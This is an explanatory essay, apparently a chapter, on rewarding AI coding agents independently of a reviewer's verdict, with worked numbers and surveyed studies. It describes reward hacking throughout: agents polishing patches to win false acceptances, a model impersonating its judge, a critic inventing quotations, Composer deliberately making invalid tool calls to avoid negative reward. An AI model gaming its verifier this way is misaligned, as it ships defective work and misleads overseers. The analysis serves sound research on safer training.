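# Rewarding AI agents independently of a downstream verifier's verdict

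## Pipelines in which a reviewer's acceptance is the reward

In many AI systems, one agent produces work and a second agent checks it before anyone uses it. For example, a coding agent writes a change to a program, and a reviewer agent accepts or rejects it. The agent that produces the work is the *worker*, and the agent, model or person that checks it is the *verifier*. The verifier's decision is the *verdict*, with v = 1 for acceptance and v = 0 for rejection. The *outcome* is whether the work was actually good, with y = 1 if it was and y = 0 if it wasn't. The outcome is often known only much later, and sometimes never.

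Developers often reward the worker when the verifier accepts its output. This *acceptance-coupled reward* is immediate and easy to produce. But the verifier sometimes accepts bad work or rejects good work, so a worker trained on its verdicts can get better at winning acceptance without getting better at the task. The alternatives keep the verifier but base the worker's reward on something else, which is usually slower, noisier or requires more laborious checking.

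### A coding agent and its reviewer

Such pipelines already run at scale in software development. On GitHub, where developers host and share code, someone who wants to change a project submits the change (a patch) in a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge or reject it. Coding agents now open pull requests, and other agents review them. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 7,416 comments that reviewer bots left on 4,532 such requests. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), an automated reviewer at OpenAI reads every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review.

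A reviewer agent can be a language model with a page of instructions. The prompt printed in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) gives the model a patch and evidence from running the tests, and lets it answer "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". The model must treat the official test results as decisive, and it may not reject a patch merely because it is large or touches many parts of the code. If a pipeline allows only two verdicts, "uncertain" has to count as a rejection or go to a person.

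A reviewer can accept defective work (a *false acceptance*) or reject sound work (a *false rejection*). *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes by coding agents, found that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of the code's quality afterwards. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study of Anthropic's Claude Code in which 45.1% of merged pull requests needed further changes. The evidence on false rejections is less clear. A study cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* traced only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests to a clear failure by the agent, but the rest were not necessarily all sound, since maintainers reject work for many reasons.

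Better reviewers would narrow the gap between v and y but not close it. The Qwen team at Alibaba argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that every verifier is a stand-in for what people want, and that people often cannot state what they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

### How a reward changes the worker

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on such a signal. The worker's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses among possible outputs, and the model's weights determine it. In each round of training, the worker produces an output, something scores it with a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a form of this adjustment that multiplies the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the output more likely by a number for how good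 the output was. A positive number makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a deployed system of this sort. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with a keystroke or ignores. In their simplified account an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion is worth

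0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so a model that maximizes reward speaks up exactly when p exceeds 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. No term in the formula refers to whether the code was any good. That matters little for autocompletion, where the person pressing the key knows what they were about to type. It matters more for a patch whose bug surfaces three weeks later.

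Verifiers also supply rewards for training full coding agents. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a second language model judges whether the worker's patch is equivalent to a human-written one, answering yes or no, and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes". *ExecCritic* (2026) includes a training variant in which the verifier is a machine-generated test. A patch that passes the official tests but fails the generated one receives 0.1 and no success bonus, so a false rejection directly lowers the worker's reward. *MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the practice to teams. Several models discuss a problem over a few turns, and each model's reward is based on a verifier's scores for its own answer and for the later answers it influenced.

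If rewards are only ever 0 or 1, every accepted patch pushes the policy towards producing more like it, even if the patch was worse than the worker's usual standard. Subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average reward, fixes this because the update then depends on whether the result was better or worse than normal. A baseline that does not depend on the particular action leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic.

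The other problem is noise. Each reward is one draw from a distribution, and the error in an average of n independent draws shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that when they trained Cursor's coding model on users' responses, the objective was so noisy that they needed large batches to see any progress.

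### The verdict as gate and the verdict as pay

A reviewer's verdict can decide which patches ship and also determine the worker's reward. The simplest pipeline uses the same verdict, v, for both. Needing a reviewer does not imply that the worker should be trained on the reviewer's verdicts, though the two ideas are easy to confuse.

Practical evidence suggests that reviewing code for developers and scoring it for training require different verifiers. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer for human developers must raise few false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many, so they accepted that it would miss some bugs. Checks used in training can be over-sensitive, and can use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. The researchers warn that one verifier serving both purposes may fail at both. Their remedy still rewards the agent according to a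 verifier's judgment, though a different verifier's, so it only partly separates the reward from verifiers' verdicts.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at picking the best patch from a set of candidates. Selecting patches with them raised the share of tasks solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When each was used as the reward in training, one gave steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The two differed in how well they separated good attempts from bad across the whole range, and in how closely their scores matched the real chance of success. These differences had little effect on picking the best patch, which depends only on the top of the ranking, but they matter in training because a reward has to be right about mediocre attempts too.

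Alternatives to acceptance-based reward still let the reviewer decide which patches ship, but its verdict no longer sets the worker's reward. The reviewer can therefore still stop a bad patch from reaching users. Its verdicts also still affect what anyone can learn about a patch, since users can't expose defects in one that never ships.

### A worked example with fixed numbers

Suppose a coding agent can work in two styles. *Careful* work puts the effort into getting the change right, and 80% of the resulting patches are sound. *Polished* work puts some of that effort into tidy formatting, a confident description and other things that tend to reassure a reviewer, and 60% of the resulting patches are sound. The reviewer accepts 90% of sound patches in either style. It accepts 20% of defective patches from careful work and 70% of those from polished work, because the polish hides the faults.

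The acceptance rate is the share of sound patches times the rate at which the reviewer accepts them, plus the same product for defective patches:

- careful: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76
- polished: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82

| Per 100 patches | Careful | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 60 |
| Sound and accepted | 72 | 54 |
| Defective and accepted | 4 | 28 |
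| Accepted in all | 76 | 82 |
| Defective share of accepted patches | 5.3% | 34.1% |

A worker whose reward is v therefore gets 0.06 more per patch by polishing, even though polishing lowers the share of sound patches by 20 points and results in seven times as many defective patches being accepted. If the agent polishes half its patches, its average reward is 0.79. With that average as the baseline, polished work scores 0.03 above it and careful work 0.03 below, so each round of updates makes polishing slightly more likely. The gap stays at 0.06 whatever the mix, so polishing keeps increasing until the agent does it on nearly every patch. If the agent began by working carefully, its acceptance rate would rise from 76% to 82%, and anyone watching that rate would think the training had worked.

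*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the average reward when a verifier makes mistakes. If a share *y* of the work is sound, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of sound work and a share *f* of defective work, the average reward is f + (a − f)y. This comes to 0.2 + 0.7y for careful patches and 0.7 + 0.2y for polished ones. Polished patches therefore get an average reward of 0.7 even if none are sound. Polish also cuts the extra reward for a sound patch from 0.7 to 0.2, so an agent that has switched to polish has less reason to also improve the code.

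Not every error-prone reviewer produces this reversal. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training under a noisy verifier and found that the direction of learning depends on the difference J = a − f. When J is positive, wrong solutions die out and the verifier's errors only slow learning, whereas when J is negative, wrong solutions take over. They trained a small model on Python tasks with artificially added errors, and the direction switched at J = 0, as predicted. The example's reviewer has a J of 0.7 on careful work and 0.2 on polished work. For an even mix of the two, it accepts 16 of every 30 defective patches, which gives a J of about 0.37 and makes it a serviceable reviewer by this test.

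Training still goes wrong because the result assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong solution. Suppose the reviewer accepted the same share f of defective patches in both styles. Careful work would earn 0.72 + 0.2f and polished work 0.54 + 0.4f, so polished work would earn more only if f exceeded 0.9, the point at which J turns negative. The threshold is much lower when the worker can influence f. If the reviewer accepts 20% of defective careful patches, polished work earns more once the reviewer accepts over 55% of defective polished patches. Cai and colleagues also assume constant error rates but acknowledge that real verifiers can violate this assumption. They cite language-model judges that accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers when the answer opened with a stock phrase.

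The example's acceptance rates for its reviewer are, if anything, optimistic. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a search for better coding agents in which a reviewer agent graded the patches, and compares its verdicts with test results. The first six reviewers accepted 89% to 100% of passing patches but also 82% to 100% of failing ones, though some of them saw very few failures. The last and strictest accepted 21% of failing patches, but only 35% of passing ones. None of them accepted 90% of good patches and only 20% of bad ones, as the example's reviewer does on careful patches.

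The last stipulation is that the outcome of each patch becomes known 30 days after it is written. The observation windows listed in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) run from three to 90 days, with one study following code for at least five months. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a 30-day count in which 3.68% of agents' pull requests drew a follow-up fix. That is of the same order as the 5.3% of accepted careful patches that are defective in the example, although follow-up fixes reveal only the defects that somebody noticed and repaired. Thirty days is a long time for a training process. Jackson and colleagues could release a new version of their model as often as every five hours, and at that pace they would release 144 versions before the first outcome was known.

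### What can replace the verdict as pay

A *decoupled reward* is one whose expected value does not change when only the verdict changes. Three kinds of reward are meant to have this property. An outcome-based reward equals y, whatever the reviewer decided. An audit-based reward depends on a trusted but resource-intensive check of the work, which an auditor carries out after a delay or on a random sample of patches. Counterfactual credit is the difference between the team's result with the worker's contribution and its result with a substitute for that contribution.

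Four yardsticks serve to compare them, and the example puts a number on each.

- *Gaming removed.* Verifier gaming means raising the chance of acceptance without raising the quality of the work. The measure is how much more the worker earns by polishing than by taking care: +0.06 per patch when pay is v, and −0.20 when pay is y.
- *Leverage removed.* Reviewer leverage is the verifier's power over the worker's reward, which it can use to extract changes or favours that have nothing to do with quality. The measure is how far the expected reward moves when the verdict flips and the patch stays the same. Under acceptance pay it moves by the full 1.
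- *Delay.* Acceptance pay arrives as soon as the reviewer has finished, and the outcome takes 30 days.
- *Variance.* This determines how many patches it takes to tell the two styles apart by their rewards. For the gap in average reward to reach twice its standard error, acceptance pay needs about 367 patches in each style. Pay from y, if every outcome came in, would need 40, because a gap of 20 points stands out from the noise far sooner than a gap of six.

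## How rewarding acceptance teaches gaming and gives the reviewer leverage

Suppose a share y of patches is sound, and the reviewer accepts a share a of the sound patches and a share f of the defective ones. The acceptance rate is then ya + (1 − y)f, where the first term is accepted sound work and the second is false acceptances. An acceptance-coupled reward gives the worker as much for a false acceptance as for an accepted sound patch, so training raises whichever term is easier to raise.

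### When false acceptances are the cheaper part

In the worked example, switching from careful to polished work loses 18 accepted sound patches per 100 and gains 24 false acceptances. If soundness fell from 80% to 60% and the reviewer stayed as strict as it is with careful work, the acceptance rate would drop by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14. But polish also raises f from 0.2 to 0.7 on the 40 patches in 100 that are now defective, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The worker's acceptance rate therefore rises by 0.06.

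Gaming also increases the reward for further gaming. When 80% of patches are sound, raising f by one point adds only 0.2 points to the acceptance rate, because the reviewer has few defective patches to let through. At 60%, it adds 0.4 points. On a hard task, where perhaps one patch in five is sound, it adds 0.8 points, so the agent gains most from false acceptances on the tasks it is worst at.

How easily a worker learns a trick also depends on whether it ever tries it, since training can only reinforce outputs the worker produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a judge model's verdict as the only reward. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and scores each one against the group's average. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 known kinds of worthless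 answer and how often the judge accepted it. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind to spread was the one with the highest product of the two rates. The kind the judge accepted most often spread first in only six.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. On these problems, a worthless answer that the judge accepted was often the only rewarded answer in its group, and training reinforced it about 2.6 times as strongly as it would have on easy problems. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one.

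These results depend on fine-tuning by Lyu and colleagues, who trained the model to give such answers because it originally did so in only 19 of 174,760 attempts. Three runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 updates. A reviewer's flaw can apparently go unexploited for a long time if the worker doesn't already tend to produce answers that trigger it. Coding agents already write descriptions and tidy their formatting, however, so training has plenty of examples of polish to reinforce.

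### Training against a single judge, and adding an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how a capable model's true accuracy changes when it trains on a weaker model's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

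The judge's reward kept rising throughout training, but true accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The verdicts also tracked the truth less and less closely. The solutions increasingly used authoritative language and included commentary written to look like the judge's own. About 90% of solutions impersonated the judge this way by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer without the answer key would have seen the reward rise and had no way of knowing when to stop training.

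In the second arm of the experiment, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted. The critic was the same model under a different prompt, and if the solver earned r, the critic earned 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a later decline more useful in practice.

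The critic's reward also depends on the verdict, and the critic learned to game the judge too. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. A prompt telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference to what it eventually learned. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking.

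In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that put no limit on the critic's visible output. The published results rely on caps of up to 150 words, which may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. Dishonesty is a bigger problem in a reviewer that stays in the pipeline to decide which patches ship, since its bad objections would keep blocking good work.

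Debate makes false acceptances harder to obtain, but the solver's reward still depends entirely on the verdict. Debate also slows training, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Critics that did not train alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than the single judge's, so adding an off-the-shelf second reviewer may not fix a pipeline. These results come from mathematics problems with definite answers, and it remains open whether a critic helps as much with questions such as whether code is maintainable.

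### How often verifiers err, and which errors matter

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, bring together 58 studies of errors in automatic verifiers. The rates vary widely, and verifiers lean in different directions:

| Verifier | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Rule comparing final answers, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge, same mathematics test | 33.6% | 16.2% |
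| AceMath-7B reward model, corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak judge with a medical checklist | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge with a science checklist | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The studies use different reference standards, so the rows are more useful for showing the range than for ranking the verifiers. For code, the closest figures come from audits of test suites. In one audit, an automated attacker searched for known-incorrect patches that would pass the official tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. That figure counts tasks with an exploitable gap in their tests, so it isn't a false acceptance rate for ordinary patches.

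Most of these rates come from fixed collections of answers, but a worker changes during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, whose false acceptance rate was 32% on answers from a weak model and 83% on answers from a strong one. These rates were measured outside training, but they give a reason to doubt an f measured on an earlier version of the worker.

The kind of error matters more than the rate. In one study in the synthesis, the experimenters randomly reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, they planted a flaw that accepted any answer with a particular feature, and the model solved only 0.6% of arithmetic problems, against 85.6% with clean rewards. The worker can exploit such a flaw by learning to produce the feature, but it has no way to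 trigger a random error. The worker did not exploit a planted flaw that gave the reward only half the time. Random errors can still do serious harm, as when a Llama model collapsed after 30% of rewards were reversed.

### Seven damaged verifiers and an exact one

Most studies of gaming have to infer the damage from a later test. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward for every output. The task concerns rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as which tool the agent is trying to use and who is asking. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The worker, a four-billion-parameter model, explains a decision by naming the features behind it. Its true score is high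 if the named features matter to the decision and together account for it.

The researchers then damaged the verifier in seven ways, trained a worker on each damaged version, and also scored every output with the exact verifier. The worker started with a score of 0.731.

| Verifier used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Working from out-of-date rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
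| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Unable to tell similar features apart | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Checks only that no needed feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only that the named features suffice | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 |

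The verifier that checks only whether the named features suffice does not penalize naming too many, so the worker learned to pad its explanations. A typical late explanation cited eight features where three would do. In the first of two runs, this verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The verifier that checks only for missing features also overstated the score, giving 0.974 against a true 0.692.

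Random errors at a rate of 15% did about as much harm as padding, which counts against the view that noise is benign. The harm from random errors was easier to see, because the noisy verifier's own scores fell even faster than the true ones, so anyone watching would have known that something was wrong. The verifier that invited padding gave near-perfect scores, which hid the harm. Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every output got the decision right, so all the outputs in a group earned the same reward, and the worker learned nothing from 137 of 150 updates.

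The language-model judge did no measurable harm, although Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected it to be gamed. They found that the verifier that invited padding ranked the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time, compared with 9% for the judge, which they audited only after these training runs. This error rate, together with whether a verifier tends to overrate or underrate work, matched the damage in the original runs fairly well, but it was available in advance only for later reruns. They estimate that overrating verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error as underrating ones.

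I would put more weight on the direction of that result than on its size.

In ten reruns on a second implementation, with different models and settings, padding lowered the true score every time, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. In the second implementation, the estimated ratio between overrating and underrating verifiers was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

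The example's reviewer has both of the dangerous properties: it badly overrates polished work, and it ranks the two styles in the wrong order.

### Gaming in a deployed coding agent

Cursor's coding model, Composer, supplies a production case. Jackson and colleagues describe two habits that it picked up from training on users' responses.

Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

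Composer's second habit was putting off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking more of them, and the rate of editing fell steeply until the developers noticed and changed the formula.

Both habits improve the agent's acceptance record by removing likely rejections from the count, rather than by fooling anyone into accepting bad code. In the worked example, the reviewer rejects 24 of every 100 careful patches. If the agent could recognise half of those in advance and get them discarded, its acceptance rate would rise from 76% to 76 out of 88, or 86%. That is a higher rate than polishing would achieve, even though the agent would not have written any more sound patches.

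Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also make gaming harder to sustain, because people with work to do complain when a model stops being useful, so each exploit becomes a bug report. Their overall results are consistent with some real improvement. In a comparison between versions, Composer's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the developers caught the excess of questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which was not part of the reward, and an exploit that no one thinks to monitor would not be caught this way.

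### The dispute over misled human raters

Human reviewers may be no better than models at resisting gaming. The best-known evidence is a 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains on a reward model fitted to people's judgments. The paper reported that this training made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks, which were answering questions about long stories and writing programs.

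The 2026 ICLR Blogposts critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious faults in the set-up. The reward model for the story questions was not given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The worker was given only an opening fragment. In 86% to 88% of cases the fragment did not contain enough to settle the answer, so the worker could improve only by being persuasive. The critics reran one of the experiments with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of gaming.

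Missing context, the critics' explanation, cannot be the whole cause of the original result. In a further run, they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the gaming did not return, so the change of model or prompting must have mattered too. The critics also reran only one setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. According to the ICLR Blogposts critique, the original researchers defended the restricted view as a realistic feature of human evaluation, though their paper had not mentioned it.

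The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute that the paper shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. They seem to be right about this. The faulty set-up is still informative about one type of pipeline, where a reviewer sees a patch and its description but cannot run the code or read the files it depends on.

### What a reviewer can extract

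Rewarding acceptance teaches the worker to game the verdict, and it also gives the reviewer leverage over the worker. The reviewer would have this leverage even if the worker never tried to deceive anyone.

Suppose the reviewer wants something unrelated to quality, such as a favourite library or a mention of its own suggestions, and rejects one otherwise acceptable patch in ten when it doesn't get it. If a careful worker refuses, its acceptance rate falls from 0.76 to 0.684. If it complies and this lowers the share of sound patches by d, its acceptance rate is 0.76 − 0.7d. The worker therefore gets more reward by complying as long as d is below 0.076/0.7, or about 0.109. A threat that affects one patch in ten is enough to make a worker rewarded for acceptance sacrifice almost 11 percentage points of soundness, while a worker whose reward was y would sacrifice none.

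A quirk in the reviewer's prompt or training has the same effect as a deliberate demand, because the worker's reward depends only on the pattern of verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the worker learned to answer in Chinese.

False rejections give the reviewer leverage when they are concentrated on a particular kind of work. In the example, the reviewer rejects eight sound patches in every 100 careful ones. If those eight are random, they mostly add noise. But suppose that rewriting an old module instead of working around it produces sound patches 90% of the time, and that the reviewer dislikes rewrites and accepts only half of the sound ones. With f still at 0.2, the acceptance rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47. The worker loses 29 points of reward by choosing an approach whose rate of sound patches is 10 points higher,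 and training will teach it to stop using that approach.

Real false rejections cluster on hard problems. The verifier whose false acceptances rose with stronger models also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A coding agent with some choice over how much to attempt would learn from such a reviewer to attempt less. The measured harm from false rejections in training is smaller than that gap suggests. In one study in the synthesis, fixing a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the final average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

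### Yes men

Economists have studied a subtler form of leverage, in which the worker tells the reviewer what the reviewer already believes. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a firm can create an incentive to conform when it tries to make its employees work hard. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model.

1. A boss needs to estimate some quantity X, such as the best value for a design parameter.
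2. An employee can investigate and obtain an estimate S, which is more accurate the harder the employee works.
3. The boss has a rougher estimate, B, and cannot see how hard the employee worked.
4. Nobody will ever learn anything more about X. The boss can therefore reward the employee only for how close S comes to B.
5. As long as the employee doesn't know B, the best way to come close to it is to find out about X, since B is itself an estimate of X.
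6. If the employee can learn something about B directly, shading the report towards B earns more. The boss then receives its own opinion back and loses some of the information it was paying for.

Suppose a bug has one of two equally likely causes. The worker's investigation identifies the right one 90% of the time, the reviewer's hunch is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reviewer accepts a diagnosis if it matches the hunch. A worker that doesn't know the hunch will match it with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 by investigating and reporting honestly, and 0.5 by guessing. Investigating raises its chance of acceptance by 16 percentage points, so it has a reason to investigate. A worker that knows the hunch can match it every time without investigating, and its diagnoses are then right 70% of the time instead of 90%. If the worker were rewarded for being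 right, honest investigation would earn 0.9 on average and copying the hunch 0.7, so knowing the hunch wouldn't remove the incentive to investigate.

Prendergast concludes that stronger incentives can increase effort but reduce honesty, and that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Conformity is therefore a fault of particular reward schemes, and a reward that simply equals the verdict is very far from an optimal contract.

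Overcoming Bias objects that the model implies sensible bosses hide their opinions until the report is in, whereas real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions well known. The post suggests that bosses do this to display dominance, or because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Reviewer agents would struggle to hide their opinions. Even if the worker never sees the reviewer's instructions, it sees thousands of verdicts during training, and each one carries some information about what the reviewer prefers. Those preferences are easiest to learn when the reviewer stays the same throughout.

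Supervising the reviewer may recreate the problem one level up. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes men, and that firms therefore tend to make pay less sensitive to performance and allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules. Competition may not help either. Cummins and Nyman (2013) found that a tournament among employees can push them towards decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions, and that individual contracts ease the problem. This is a reason to be cautious about pipelines in which several coding agents compete for one reviewer's approval.

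There is little evidence that AI reviewers use their verdicts to get something from other agents. Economic models show what an incentive rewards, and the switch to Chinese shows that a worker will adapt to an irrelevant preference, but neither involves a reviewer doing this. The closest case is the critic in the debate experiment, which had a stake in rejection and stopped conceding, but a separate judge made the decision. Pipelines that also reward the reviewer for acceptances could drift into mutual approval. The evidence on gaming is much stronger, though it comes mainly from mathematics and small models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification in agentic work, only audits. Shum and colleagues' comparison of two verifiers for coding agents comes close to such a study, but it measured how well training worked, not how the agents' patches changed to suit the verifier.

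## Paying each agent from the true outcome

The simplest way to remove the verdict from the worker's reward is to score each agent's own output against a trusted reference, such as a known answer, and ignore what later agents did with it. In the worked example, the coding agent's reward is then y, so polishing lowers it but refusing the reviewer's demands does not.

### Three roles and one answer key

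This is easiest to try on mathematics problems, because their answers are known. *MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model at Tencent to play three roles. A solver writes a solution, a verifier looks for errors and writes a bug report, and a corrector revises the solution using the report. If the verifier finds no errors, the process stops. Otherwise the verifier and corrector take turns, for at most five steps in total during training.

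The usual way to reward such a team is to give every step the score of the final answer. Suppose the solver's solution is right, the verifier reports a bug that isn't there, and the corrector still ends up with the right answer. The bug report then earns a positive reward, and training makes false alarms more likely. MarsRL replaces the shared score with three separate rules:

- The solver earns a positive reward if its own solution matches the reference answer and a negative one if it doesn't, whatever the verifier reported.
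- The verifier earns a positive reward for passing a right solution or flagging a wrong one, and a negative reward for either mistake.
- The corrector earns a positive reward if its revised solution matches the reference answer.

The false alarm now receives a negative reward even when the team gets the answer right. These rules also speed up training. No reward depends on later steps, so each agent's output can be used for training as soon as it is complete, without waiting for the full five-step run, which can reach 320,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

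The corrector's rule is cruder than the others because it gives the same reward for repairing a wrong solution as for leaving a right one alone. A corrector that receives a false alarm can therefore earn its reward by copying the solution unchanged. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a finer scheme that scores how a solution changes after criticism. It gives the largest reward for making a wrong solution right, the largest penalty for making a right one wrong, and smaller amounts for solutions that stay right or stay wrong.

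Liu and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 93.3% on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest, and from 64.9% to 73.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems. Both comparisons set the solver working alone before training against the whole team after it. The like-for-like figures are these:

| | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after | BeyondAIME, before | BeyondAIME, after |
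|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 86.5% | 91.1% | 64.9% | 70.2% |
| Whole team | 85.6% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 73.8% |

Before training, the verifier and corrector made the results slightly worse. Afterwards they added 2.2 points on one test and 3.6 on the other.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of the separate rewards. Liu and colleagues compared ways of choosing training examples, trained some roles without the others, and paired their verifier and corrector with other companies' solvers, but they did not train the same team with every agent rewarded by the final answer's score. One result also suggests a different explanation for the gain. Training only on the verifier's and corrector's outputs raised the solver's AIME accuracy to 90.4%, compared with 89.5% when training only on the solver's own outputs. It also lengthened the solver's answers from about 19,000 tokens to 28,000,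 compared with 23,000 when training only on the solver's outputs. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to reason at greater length, which it might also have learned from a shared reward.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the missing comparison, though only for a critic. The critic comments on an answer, and a second model, which isn't trained, uses the comments to revise it. When the critic was rewarded for the correctness of the revised answer, it became too cautious and encouraged the second model to change nothing. When the reward favoured successful corrections, the critic became too aggressive and led the second model to spoil answers that had been right. Neither reward made the critic reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

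Rewarding the critic directly for correct judgments fixed that, but did little to improve the revised answers. On a standard mathematics test with a small Qwen model, an earlier method that rewards only the revised answer produced a critic that judged 69.3% of answers correctly, and 46.1% of the revised answers were right. Rewarding only judgment gave 78.7% and 45.9%. Rewarding judgment first, then combining both rewards in a second stage, gave 82.8% and 48.6%. The earlier method used a different training algorithm, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that an agent whose job is to help others should get some reward for helping. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which concerns agents that build web pages, uses the same order: the critic first learns to diagnose correctly and is only later rewarded for improving the page, since that reward comes late and depends on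 another agent's skill.

### Forecasts and the part that luck plays

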